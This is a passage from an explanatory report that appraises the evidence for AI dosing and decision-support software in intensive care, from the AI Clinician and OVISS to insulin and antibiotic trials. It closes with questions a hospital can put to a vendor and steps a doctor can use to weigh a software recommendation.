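In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agree that the no-drug score is misleading, because it ignores every patient who received a drug and so describes only the healthiest. They deny that this affects the AI Clinician, which recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also dismiss the single patient as cherry-picked. They point out that the doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances.

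The second point is fair, as one patient treated by a different model proves little about the AI Clinician. The first is weaker, because the software's average recommendations don't show which patients most affect its score. A policy can recommend plenty of vasopressor to very ill patients and still be scored on stable ones, if those are the only patients whose doctors agreed with it. An effective sample size for patients in shock would be a better answer.

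Komorowski and colleagues also simulated the doctors' own treatment choices, and their model predicted 22.47% mortality, against an actual 22.5%. This is a useful check on how well the model reproduces what happened, but it can't show whether the model is right about treatments that doctors rarely chose.

The reply describes the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that is not ready for clinical use. It also refers to guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare as a way to use such records safely. Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, published them in January 2019. Jeter and colleagues seem to be referring to these guidelines when they complain that the AI Clinician gives no intermediate rewards, such as for an adequate blood pressure, although its developers had themselves criticised omitting such rewards.

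### Sicker patients get more drug

Even with plenty of matching patients, the comparison can go wrong because doctors choose treatments based on the patient's condition. Suppose a drug has no effect, and doctors are treating 200 patients with it. Half of the patients are moderately ill, and 10% of them die. The other half are severely ill, and 50% of them die. Doctors give the high dose to 20 of the moderately ill patients and 80 of the severely ill.

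| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 2 of 20 die | 8 of 80 die |
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 die | 10 of 20 die |
| All patients | 42 of 100 die | 18 of 100 die |

The useless drug seems to more than double the risk of death because of confounding, in which the effect of a treatment gets mixed up with the reasons for giving it. If the record shows how ill each patient was, an analyst can compare patients within each row, and the difference disappears. Without that information, the error remains no matter how much data is collected.

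Importance weighting has the same limit. The probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 describe what doctors do for patients who look alike *in the record*. The weights can't correct for anything the doctors acted on but nobody charted, such as mottled skin.

Confounding also affects the AI Clinician's other main claim, that mortality was lowest when doctors gave the dose the software would have recommended. Patients received a vasopressor dose very close to the recommended one 58% of the time. Doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the software would have given them 30% of the time. Even if those periods never overlapped, doctors gave none and the software recommended none for the remaining 53% of the time. So at least 53 of the 58 percentage points came from times when both chose no vasopressor. Patients who don't need vasopressors tend to be less ill and more likely to survive, whether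 or not the software gives good advice.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues add another caution about this result. They had averaged the difference between actual and recommended doses over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre of fluid more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. When they added up the differences without letting them cancel, the result was different.

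### OVISS and the decision to add vasopressin

A more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), dealt with a narrower decision. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to train a program to decide, hour by hour, whether a patient already on noradrenaline should start vasopressin. They then tested the resulting rule on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

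The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The rule would have started it at a median noradrenaline dose of 0.20 mcg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 for the doctors. The invented patient's doctor plans to give noradrenaline at 0.20 mcg/kg/min, so a rule like this might well recommend adding vasopressin to it.

The rule had a higher estimated reward than the doctors' decisions under importance weighting. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73–0.91). These results have a clear advantage over the AI Clinician's evidence because they don't rely on importance weighting alone.

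However, doctors seldom did exactly what the rule recommended. In 2,362 patients, the doctors started vasopressin and the rule would have too, but the hour matched in only 338 (14%). The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a website that reviews critical care studies, notes that with so little overlap a few patients can receive very large weights. Kalimouttou and colleagues capped the weights to keep the results stable, which introduces some bias. The appraisal also notes that they gave no data on how accurately they had modelled the doctors' decisions.

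The reward is also open to question. According to The Bottom Line, it gives 1 point for each hour survived, subtracts 20 for death, and adds points for improvements such as a lower noradrenaline dose. On the survival and death points alone, a patient who dies after 44 hours scores 24, the same as one who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours. *ABC'S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to such studies, adds that small repeated rewards can add up and influence the policy too much.

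Kalimouttou and colleagues tested how much their results depended on their design choices. The results were no longer statistically significant when they weighted each part of the reward equally or used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. When they discounted later rewards slightly more, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval included 1, meaning no effect. Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that if small changes in the reward lead to very different policies, researchers have found a problem with their specification, not the best policy. The OVISS finding is fragile, but OVISS doesn't clearly fail that test, because a result can lose significance without the policy changing much.

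A hidden factor could explain away the lower mortality if it were linked both to following the rule and to survival by a ratio of about 1.46. The data did not include the source of infection or how soon surgeons drained it, and either could plausibly have an effect of that size in septic shock. The team also checked outcomes that the rule could not affect, such as whether death fell in an odd or even hour, and found no significant link. The interval ran from 0.94 to 1.44, so the check could have missed a false association about as strong as the one they reported.

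Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effects and call for randomised trials before bedside use. The Bottom Line also supports a real-world evaluation, with a clinician checking the advice, but would first update the program with newer methods.

### When the records put events in the wrong order

In the 2026 paper *Off by a beat*, Shengpu Tang of Emory University and three colleagues reported a timing error in studies that use reinforcement learning for sepsis. They found the error in 80% of the studies they examined, according to Emory University, and Tang had made it in his own earlier work.

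The error arises when developers cut a record into equal time windows. Suppose that in a window from 8:00 to noon, a patient's mean arterial pressure is 52 mmHg for the first hour, a nurse starts noradrenaline at 9:00, and the pressure stays at 72 until noon. The average for the window is 67. The usual method puts that average in the same row as the noradrenaline, so the program learns from data in which the patient's pressure seems adequate when the nurse starts the drug, even though the average is that high largely because of the drug.

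Jeter and colleagues described this error in their 2019 critique of the AI Clinician, warning that the program could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Tang and colleagues later measured how common the error is and estimated the harm it does. In their simulations, policies with the error gave too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and left mortality unchanged. With the timing corrected, simulated mortality fell by 8–10%.

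Testing on another hospital's patients won't reveal the error if the developers cut those records in the same way. The program then predicts the test data well because it learned from records with the same mistake.

To correct this, Tang and colleagues propose pairing the summary of one window with the treatment in the *next* window. The average of 67 at noon would go with whatever the staff did between noon and 4:00 p.m.

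Long windows still cause errors after the correction. The program links the noradrenaline that the nurse started at 9:00 a.m. to the pressure between 4:00 and 8:00 a.m., before it fell, so the fall that prompted the treatment appears to come after it. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, looked for this reversal in real intensive care records of insulin infusions. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same window, the processed data reversed their order more than 70% of the time.

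Frost and colleagues then measured the consequences in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where they could test treatment decisions on 30 virtual patients. They trained three kinds of program on the original, irregularly timed decisions and on versions cut into fixed intervals. Every program trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from. Yet evaluation on the processed records predicted that these programs would do 1.5 to 3 times better than they did. The predictions were reasonably accurate on the original data.

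This evidence is unusually direct because it compares a record-based score with the result the score was supposed to predict. But it comes from simulated diabetes, and Frost and colleagues note that their simulator may be more sensitive to lost information than real patients would be. They also drew the times between decisions at random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The size of the error in sepsis could be quite different.

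They advise keeping the real times of decisions and using methods that allow for uneven gaps. Shorter windows may partly help. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun found the best overall performance and stability with steps of one or two hours. That comparison also relied on off-policy evaluation, so it shares some of the weaknesses described here.

### Testing for obviously dangerous advice

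A hospital can check whether software recommends plainly dangerous treatment without estimating how patients would have fared. Festor, Jia and colleagues, a group that included three of the AI Clinician's developers, did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment, and counted how often doctors' recorded treatment met each definition.

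| Hazard | Patient's condition | How often doctors did it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 53.7% of 29,089 |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| No fluid | Low arterial pressure and low pressure in the large veins | 53.8% of 661 |
| Maximum fluid dose | Normal arterial pressure, over 10 litres of fluid retained and high pressure in the large veins | 37.4% of 9,409 |

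Across 984,269 points in the records, the doctors' treatment met one of these definitions of a hazard 21,489 times. The AI Clinician's recommendations did so 20,079 times, about 6.6% fewer. The software did better than the doctors on three hazards, but the difference on withholding fluid was not statistically significant.

The team then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. The new version still recommended 18,929 of them, 12% fewer than the doctors made. Zhao argues that developers should not rely on penalties alone to enforce firm clinical limits, because a reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. A separate rule that blocks hazardous recommendations would remove all 18,929.

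But some of those recommendations may have been right. Festor and colleagues point out that doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately, for example after certain kinds of bleeding around the brain. Some patients with untreated low pressure were probably dying, despite attempts to exclude them. Because of such cases, the hazard counts make the doctors' care look worse than it was. A block that withholds the advice and prompts the clinician for a judgement would suit these cases better than one that substitutes another dose.

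The study also shows that value scores mean little on their own and are much harder to interpret than hazard counts. Festor and colleagues estimated a value of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the safer version and 0 for the doctors. If the scale is still −100 to +100, a score of 0 means that half the doctors' patients died, and 99.5 means that almost none would have died under the original program. But in the Boston records that the AI Clinician learned from, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days.

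Other safety checks examine what drives a recommendation. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy that achieved the best survival possible in a public model of sepsis built from about 17,000 patient records. Gross then removed individual inputs and found that the policy depended mostly on the doses a patient had already received, and much less on how the patient's condition was changing. Such a program may largely continue whatever the doctors were doing, and its survival score did not show this.

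### Every study reports a win

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, Otten, Jagesar and colleagues reviewed 36 papers published up to March 2022. All 36 reported that the software outperformed intensive care clinicians, but only in tests on past records. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be high in every paper, mainly because of how the researchers had evaluated the software. The reviewers found no study in which reinforcement learning had improved patients' outcomes.

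A favourable result is weak evidence for any one program if the test gives that result every time. The title *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* is accurate in one important respect, because it specifies that the performance was on MIMIC-III, the database of Boston patients from which the AI Clinician also learned.

The pattern has continued since that review. Frost and colleagues looked at 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that trained programs on past records. Three tested the program prospectively in people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on past records alone.

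In September 2026, Zhao proposed six stages of evidence for such software. Developers first show that the decision problem makes clinical sense, and then that the records can support the comparison, which includes checking for confounding and timing errors. They estimate the policy's value only after that, and then test whether the estimate holds under different assumptions. The last two stages are a prospective study in real use and continued monitoring afterwards. Other people might divide the stages differently, but the order is useful. The error that Tang and colleagues found belongs to the second stage, so a better estimate in the third can't make up for it.

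### Questions for a vendor

A buyer doesn't need to repeat the statistics to find out whether a vendor has done these checks. The questions below apply to software that learned its doses from past patients.

- What is the effective sample size, both overall and for patients in shock? If a test on 10,000 patients has an effective size of 40, an estimate of 80% survival could easily be wrong by 12 percentage points in either direction.
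- How many deaths does the claimed score imply? Ask for the doctors' score as well, and compare it with the number of patients who actually died. If the two don't agree, the software's score is not reliable either.
- How do simple policies score on the same test? These should include giving no drugs and following the hospital's current protocol. If giving no drugs beats the doctors, the test is at fault.
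- How many earlier patients in a similar condition received the recommended dose, and what does the screen show when there were very few?
- What did the doctors know that the records leave out? A vendor should be able to name specific gaps, such as when surgeons drained an infection, and estimate how large a hidden effect would cancel the claimed benefit.
- What information could the software use at 9:00 for a decision at 9:00? Ask to see one patient's original record beside the processed version, with the time of each measurement, laboratory result and dose change.
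- Does the benefit remain with a different time step, a different reward or a different discount? The vendor should show the unfavourable results too.
- Did the test include other hospitals and later years? Zhao warns that randomly splitting one set of records can hide differences between hospitals and changes in practice over time.
- Which doses can the software never recommend, and does a fixed rule or only a penalty prevent them? The hospital can write its own list of dangerous cases and ask the vendor to run them.
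- Has the software been through a randomised trial, or at least silent running on live data? If the vendor has only past records, ask it to replace "outperforms doctors" in its sales material with a description of what it measured.

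## What trials in patients have found

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the software's guidance. Both groups then have roughly equal numbers of very ill patients, and of patients with signs that nobody charted, such as mottled skin. This removes most of the confounding that makes old records hard to interpret.

A trial of recommendation software can measure whether staff followed the advice, whether the patient reached the target, and whether the patient did better. For the invented patient, these outcomes would be that her doctor sets the pump to 0.30 mcg/kg/min, her mean arterial pressure rises to 65 mmHg, and she survives or leaves intensive care sooner. Her pressure could stay at 60 even if her doctor followed the advice, or reach 65 without improving her chance of survival.

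Few trials have tested treatment-recommending software in patients. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) reports only 86 randomised evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings worldwide up to 2024. In intensive care, most trials of dosing advice concern insulin and antibiotics. The AI Clinician and OVISS, which learned from past treatment, do not appear to have been tested in a randomised trial by October 2026.

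### Staff rarely refused the advice

In 2014, Dubois and colleagues enrolled 1,550 patients in Leuven, Hasselt and Amsterdam in the LOGIC-2 trial. Nurses used the LOGIC-Insulin program to dose 777 of them, and used their own judgement and local guidelines to dose the other 773, aiming for the same glucose range. Nurses overrode less than 2% of the program's about 20,900 recommendations, changing the dose by at least one unit an hour 147 times and by a smaller amount 240 times.

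The researchers considered only 14 of the 147 larger changes justified. Some of the researchers had helped develop the program, and other judges might have agreed with the nurses more often.

The 2% figure also excludes periods when nurses stopped using the program. In 80 of the 777 patients (10%), they did so for more than eight hours. A hospital that monitors only overrides would miss these periods, because nurses can't override advice they didn't request.

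Roggeveen and colleagues tested AutoKinetics in two Amsterdam hospitals between February 2018 and March 2020. The patients were receiving antibiotics for a suspected or confirmed infection, and either needed vasopressors or had raised lactate, a sign of poor circulation. The team analysed 132 patients whose doctors saw the software's advice and 120 who received standard doses. Doctors rejected fewer than 2% of the recommendations. However, they had to enter each order by hand, so a doctor could accept the advice on the screen and then order something else. Roggeveen and colleagues think this was uncommon, since the doses patients received varied widely.

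In *Achievement of therapeutic antibiotic exposures using Bayesian dosing software*, Chai, Tu and colleagues (2024) tested a program called ID-ODS in four intensive care units in Brisbane, one of them for children. Clinical pharmacists ran the software and passed its recommendations to the treating team. The team accepted all 20, though advice is probably harder to refuse from a pharmacist than from a tablet computer.

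Staff usually accepted the software's advice in these trials, so when a trial found no benefit to patients, it was probably not because staff ignored the software. But acceptance of insulin advice, which a nurse can soon check against the next glucose reading, is a poor guide to how doctors would respond to a vasopressor dose recommended by a learned policy.

### Insulin software kept glucose closer to the target

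In LOGIC-2, the median patient's glucose was in the target range 67% of the time with the software and 47% of the time without it. The main outcome was a penalty score from 0 to 100 that rises as glucose moves further outside the range. The median score was 10.8 with the software and 17.1 without it. Glucose fell dangerously low (below 40 mg/dL) in seven patients with the software and nine without.

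The improvement varied by hospital, with the penalty score falling by 3.6 points in Leuven, 10.1 in Hasselt and 15.1 in Amsterdam. The developers had based the program partly on the practice of Leuven's nurses, who already kept average glucose within the range without the software. In the other two hospitals, average glucose was above the range when nurses managed it alone and within the range when they used the software. A hospital considering such a program should measure its own glucose control first, because a unit that already controls glucose as well as Leuven's has much less to gain.

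In an earlier trial, LOGIC-1, held only in Leuven, Van Herpe and colleagues randomly assigned patients to the program or to experienced nurses. MDedge's *Computer Algorithm Improved ICU Glucose Control* reports that average glucose was 106 mg/dL in both the software group (149 patients) and the nurse group (151 patients). Dubois and colleagues report that the software nevertheless improved control and reduced mild lows. Steady readings can produce the same average as highs and lows that cancel out.

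Part of the improvement in LOGIC-2 may have come from measuring more often. The software prompted a new glucose reading every 2.3 hours on average (about ten blood samples a day), while nurses choosing for themselves measured every 3.0 hours (about eight). Nurses who measured ten times a day might also have caught more of the drift in glucose without any dosing advice. The trial can't separate the effect of more frequent measurement from that of the advice. Dubois and colleagues suggest that nurses may save some effort by not having to work out the dose, but they didn't measure this.

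The trial may also have understated the software's effect. Each nurse looked after two or three patients, who could be in different groups. A nurse who saw the program's advice for one patient might have applied it to the next.

None of this led to a clear difference in how patients fared. About 12% of each group had died by 90 days, and the median stay in intensive care was three days in both groups. Among patients who arrived with sepsis, 20% of the software group developed a new infection, against 33% of the other group (p = 0.034). However, the researchers examined several subgroups and many outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one or two results like this were likely to turn up by chance.

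With 775 patients in each group, LOGIC-2 had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from about 12% to 7.5%. Slightly steadier glucose is unlikely to have so large an effect, so the trial does not rule out a modest effect on survival.

Other insulin programs have weaker evidence on whether they improve glucose control. For STAR, which adjusts treatment to limit the risk of low glucose, Dubois and colleagues cite a retrospective analysis from two intensive care units. Such an analysis has no randomly assigned comparison group, so changes in staffing, feeding or the kind of patient admitted could explain some of the result.

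### Accurate dosing toward a target that didn't help

Both groups in LOGIC-2 had the same glucose target, so the trial did not test whether that target was worth reaching. Researchers had been arguing about that since 2001, when a trial of 1,548 surgical patients in Leuven reported that lowering glucose to roughly the normal fasting range cut deaths from 8% to 4.6%. NICE-SUGAR, a much larger trial in several countries, later found the opposite. According to The Bottom Line's *TGC-Fast*, deaths within 90 days rose from 24.9% to 27.5% when staff aimed for 81–108 mg/dL instead of keeping glucose below 180. That is about one extra death for every 38 patients.

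Either the tight range itself or the way staff dosed insulin to reach it could have caused the extra deaths. In the tight group, 6.85% of patients had at least one severe low, compared with 0.5% of the others. *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, the protocol for a later trial, describes the NICE-SUGAR dosing protocol as unvalidated and potentially unreliable. It criticises the use of insulin boluses (single large doses) and of glucose measurements that may have been inaccurate. Developers of LOGIC-Insulin helped write this paper, so they had an interest in blaming the dosing. Their criticism is still plausible, because the frequent severe lows suggest that patients were getting too much insulin at times.

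The later trial was TGC-Fast, which Gunst and colleagues published in 2023 as *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*. Between 2018 and 2022, they randomly assigned 9,230 patients in 11 Belgian intensive care units to one of two blood-glucose targets. In the tight group, nurses used LOGIC-Insulin to aim for 80–110 mg/dL. In the liberal group, they gave insulin only if glucose went above 215 mg/dL and then aimed for 180–215. An alert reminded them when to start or stop insulin but didn't suggest a dose.

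| | Severe low glucose: tight target | Severe low glucose: looser target | Deaths within 90 days: tight target | Deaths within 90 days: looser target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE-SUGAR (6,104 patients) | 6.85% | 0.5% | 27.5% | 24.9% |
| TGC-Fast (9,230 patients) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 10.5% | 10.1% |

The software seems to have removed most of the danger of aiming for low blood glucose. Some of the difference between the trials must have other causes, because NICE-SUGAR's patients were much more likely to die whichever glucose target they were given. Intravenous feeding, which raises glucose and the need for insulin, may also have differed. The TGC-Fast protocol describes NICE-SUGAR's patients as not receiving it early, but The Bottom Line lists high rates of early intravenous feeding among the criticisms of that trial.

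But tighter control brought patients no clear benefit. The two groups in TGC-Fast were ready to leave intensive care at the same rate (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.96–1.04). The confidence interval for the difference in deaths runs from about 0.8 percentage points fewer with tight control to 1.7 more, so a large reduction in deaths is very unlikely. Patients with sepsis did no better with tight control either, and across all patients the rate of new infections was the same in both groups. This does not support the infection result from LOGIC-2, although LOGIC-2 compared ways of dosing and TGC-Fast compared targets.

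Severe kidney injury was, however, less common in the tight group (7.2% versus 8.6%), and fewer patients in that group needed dialysis or a similar treatment. The Bottom Line treats this as a hypothesis for another trial because the researchers did not correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

The two groups' glucose levels also differed less than their targets suggest. More than half of the liberal group never received insulin, and median morning glucose was 140 mg/dL in that group and 107 in the tight group. TGC-Fast therefore shows that lowering glucose from about 140 to 107 does little for most patients, but it doesn't establish that leaving glucose at 200 is harmless.

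The trials indicate that LOGIC-Insulin can hold glucose in a range the hospital chooses, with few severe lows. A hospital can set a higher range than the one used in TGC-Fast. Neither LOGIC-2 nor TGC-Fast showed that controlling glucose this way improves survival. Dubois and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which computer-guided tight control also had no clinical advantage over looser control by nurses.

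### Antibiotic doses and an assumed target

AutoKinetics made a very large difference for one antibiotic and no significant difference for the other three. Roggeveen and colleagues counted a patient as a success if drug exposure in the first 24 hours reached 75% of the software's target.

| Antibiotic | Reached target with AutoKinetics | Reached target with standard doses |
|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin | 29 of 42 (69%) | 1 of 29 (3%) |
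| Ceftriaxone | 37 of 39 (95%) | 31 of 32 (97%) |
| Meropenem | 12 of 19 (63%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Vancomycin | 12 of 12 (100%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |

Missing data do not explain the ciprofloxacin result. Blood samples were unavailable for seven of the 49 ciprofloxacin patients in the software group and 14 of the 43 in the other group. If all seven had missed the target and all 14 had reached it, 59% of the software group would still have reached the target, compared with 35% of the other group.

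It is less clear that personalised dosing caused the improvement. The median dose was 2,600 mg a day with the software and 1,000 mg without. Three-quarters of the software group got at least 2,000 mg, and three-quarters of the standard group got no more than 1,200 mg. Doubling every patient's ciprofloxacin dose, without any software, might have achieved much of the same improvement. To find out how much the software adds, a trial would have to compare it with a higher fixed dose.

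The 3% also depends on the target, which assumed a minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC) of 1 mg/L. Ewoldt, Abdulla and colleagues (2022), in *Model-informed precision dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics and ciprofloxacin in critically ill patients*, used a similar target for ciprofloxacin but based the MIC on the likely bacteria. They also estimated exposure once drug levels had settled, whereas Roggeveen and colleagues used the first 24 hours. By this measure, 40% of ciprofloxacin patients were on target before the software had changed any doses. How well ordinary ciprofloxacin dosing appears to work therefore depends on the definition. Roggeveen and colleagues report that standard doses seldom reached lower targets either, but nobody has established which target leads to more cures.

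The software had less room to help with the other three antibiotics. Nearly every patient on ceftriaxone or vancomycin reached the target on standard doses. For meropenem, the software group did worse, though with so few patients this could be chance. The team later compared predicted drug levels with measured ones and found large errors in the meropenem and ceftriaxone models. The meropenem errors made underdosing more likely, which is consistent with the software group's worse results. A hospital can't assume that a program that doses one antibiotic well will do the same for another, even when both models come from the same developers and pass the same checks.

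Patients in the software group died slightly less often within 28 days (34% against 40%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Septic shock was also less common in the software group from the start (36% against 53%), which alone would tend to mean more deaths in the standard-dose group. Doctors had enrolled 349 patients before asking for consent, and the team could include only the 252 with consent. Losing the other 97 may have helped to unbalance the groups. The pandemic stopped the trial at about three-quarters of its planned size. Even with balanced groups, a trial of 252 patients has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths only if the fall is very large, such as from 40% to 24%.

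Roggeveen and colleagues conclude that large dose changes were safe. Of the 36 patients who received more than twice the standard dose, 44% developed new kidney injury, compared with 42% of the standard group. With so few patients, the true rate at the higher dose could plausibly be between about 28% and 61%, so the result is reassuring but doesn't rule out harm.

### Advice that arrived after the first day

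AutoKinetics could recommend a dose before the patient had received any antibiotic. In the DOLPHIN trial, which included 388 patients in eight Dutch hospitals, Ewoldt and colleagues instead waited for a measured drug level. Patients in both groups started on standard doses, and the first blood sample was taken a median of about 19 hours later. A commercial dosing program combined the measurement with a model of the drug, and doctors received its recommendation within another 12 hours.

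By the third day, 59.5% of patients in the software group were on target, compared with 60.4% on standard dosing. The software group spent a median of ten days in intensive care and the standard group eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Death rates within 28 days were also similar, at 26.5% in the software group and 24.6% in the standard group.

The software failed at getting patients to the target, so this trial can't show whether reaching it helps them. This failure probably had several causes. Only 38% of patients in the software group had a recommended dose change after the first sample. The protocol capped the size of each change and the total daily dose, so some patients below the target stayed there. Patients' kidney function and fluid balance also changed quickly, so a dose calculated from one day's sample may not have suited them the next day. Chai and colleagues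 add that some models predicted total drug levels, while the laboratory measured only the portion not bound to protein.

Chai and colleagues also used their own software late, only for patients who had missed the target after 24 hours. They did not randomise patients, but compared 108 treated over about a year, when doctors chose the doses, with 48 treated over the following ten months, when the software was available. Among courses of treatment that had missed the target on the first day, the median time to reach it was 36 hours with the software and 96 hours without. The 96-hour figure is the longest time the study allowed, because most of the patients treated without the software never reached the target.

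The study's main outcome was the time to reach the target. Across all patients, this did not differ significantly, with a median of 8.7 hours before the software was introduced and 14.3 hours afterwards. The outcome was a poor choice because staff used the software only after the first 24 hours, so it can't have affected either median.

In 12 of the 20 courses, the software recommended only giving the same total daily dose over longer infusions, which keeps the drug concentration above the minimum for more of the day. A hospital could adopt longer infusions as a general rule without any software.

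About 10% of patients died in hospital in each period. Chai and colleagues also estimated that every dollar spent on the software saved $173, because patients in the second period left intensive care about two days sooner. They warn that they did not adjust for other differences between the periods. This warning deserves more weight than the savings estimate, especially because the first period began in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

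### Two mortality findings that did not concern treatment advice

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed randomised trials, up to November 2025, of software intended to influence decisions in real time. It found ten trials, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support.

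In eight of the ten trials, the software improved some part of the process of care, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was getting worse, how closely they followed a protocol, or how stable the patient's readings were. Two trials reported fewer deaths, one testing a model that predicts sepsis and the other an early-warning system based on machine learning.

Either kind of warning could plausibly save lives by bringing a doctor to the bedside sooner or getting antibiotics started hours earlier. Staff use dosing software on patients they are already treating, and it has to improve on the dose a clinician would have chosen. The two mortality results are therefore not evidence that a recommended dose of noradrenaline, insulin or ciprofloxacin saves lives. A vendor who cites this review to support a dosing product should be able to name a trial in which staff used that product,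 or at least another product that recommends doses.

Munoz and colleagues also found that reports often left out the algorithm's version, its training data and how staff had interacted with it. A hospital that doesn't know the version can't tell whether the program on sale is the one tested in the trial.

### Trials without results yet

*Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, is the most relevant registered trial of a language model. Investigators plan to enrol about 1,000 adults, starting at two community hospitals, MetroWest Medical Center and St. Vincent Hospital. In late May 2026, the registry still listed the trial as not yet enrolling.

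On admission to intensive care, each patient's notes, laboratory results and imaging reports will go to ChatGPT-5 with identifying details removed. For half of the patients, the admitting team will see the answer, which includes a main diagnosis, up to five alternatives, further information to collect and a ranked list of treatments. For the other half, the investigators will keep the answer without showing it to the team. They can later check whether the model's advice was equally good in both groups or better in one by chance.

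The main outcome is a combined count of medical errors during the first seven days in intensive care. Reviewers who don't know which group a patient was in will judge the errors from the chart. An error count is more directly related to patients' health than a drug level is, but it still depends on what doctors wrote down and what the reviewers consider a mistake. Deaths within 90 days are a secondary outcome. If a quarter of patients would normally die, a trial of 1,000 has an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 18%, so it will probably not show whether the advice saves lives.

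The model also gives its advice only once. For the invented patient, it might recommend adding vasopressin on admission, but it would not offer advice on her noradrenaline four hours later. The developer may well have replaced the model by the time the results come out, and hospitals will have to judge how far the findings apply to the new one.

Smaller, earlier-stage studies examine how clinicians judge the software's advice. Tundra Space's *Evaluation of the Feasibility and Effectiveness of Generative AI-Assisted Multidisciplinary Decision Support* describes a pilot in which 15 participants work both with and without a generative AI system in a medical intensive care unit. They rate its usefulness, their workload and their confidence in questionnaires, so the pilot can show whether doctors like the advice but not whether it is good. Tundra Space also lists a University of Pennsylvania study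 of whether treatment recommendations from software are safe, appropriate and indistinguishable from those of real clinicians. Clinicians in that study review written cases of sepsis and lung failure, so their answers don't affect any patient's treatment.

A larger trial in Pittsburgh tests something between an alarm and a recommendation. According to Decentrialz's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation*, a program continuously checks patients' electronic records and generates an alert when a clinician's decision is unusual. The trial compares alerts that the software shows with alerts that it keeps hidden. Its registry entry gives a start date of June 2025 and a target of 3,000 patients. The program would not propose 0.30 for the invented patient, but it might generate an alert if a doctor gave her no vasopressor.

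## Weighing one recommendation against your own plan

The invented patient's doctor plans to give noradrenaline at 0.20 mcg/kg/min, and the software on the tablet recommends 0.30. She has a few minutes to choose a rate for the pump. Knowing how well the software performs on average is only of limited help, because any tool, good or poor, can be right or wrong about a single patient.

Habli and colleagues see a dilemma for the doctor. If she takes the time to form her own opinion, the software adds little, but if she accepts its advice blindly, she has less control over the treatment and less understanding of the reasons for it. The dilemma is milder in practice, because she needs a plan with or without the software, and comparing her number with the software's takes seconds when the two are close. Most of the extra work comes when they are far apart, which is also when the advice could make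 a difference.

### Eight steps and what supports them

| Step | For the invented patient | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Form a plan before looking | Note 0.20 and the reason for it | Reasoning, with some experiments outside intensive care |
| 2. Check the inputs | Confirm her weight, the pressure reading and the current pump rate | Reasoning from known errors in records |
| 3. Measure the gap | 0.10, or 50% above the plan | Reasoning, with evidence on how much doctors' doses vary |
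| 4. Compare the information behind each dose | Look for facts missing from the record, or from the doctor's plan | Research on statistical and clinical judgement |
| 5. Compare the harms of each error | Too little blood to the organs, or too much strain on the heart | Evidence that both harms occur, but judgement about which is worse |
| 6. Choose a reversible step | Try 0.25 | Reasoning from how fast the body clears the drug |
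| 7. Reassess at a set time | Look again in 15 minutes | Reasoning, with evidence that most dose increases fail |
| 8. Call a colleague | If the gap is large and she can't explain it | Ethical argument, which other ethicists dispute |

Nobody appears to have tested the sequence as a whole. It also assumes that the patient can safely wait a few minutes. If her blood pressure is collapsing, staff should treat her first and consult the tablet afterwards.

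Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, argue against any standard protocol for such disagreements because their causes vary too much. This is a good reason to reject a rule such as "always take the average". The steps above set only the order of the questions, so two doctors who follow them may still choose different doses.

### Planning before looking

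Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, warn that a physician who sees the machine's diagnosis first could fit her own to it. The same could happen with a dose. A doctor who would have chosen 0.20 might see 0.30, settle on 0.28, and take the small difference as confirmation. Kempt and Nagel suggest either software that only responds to the physician or an appeal to professional ethics.

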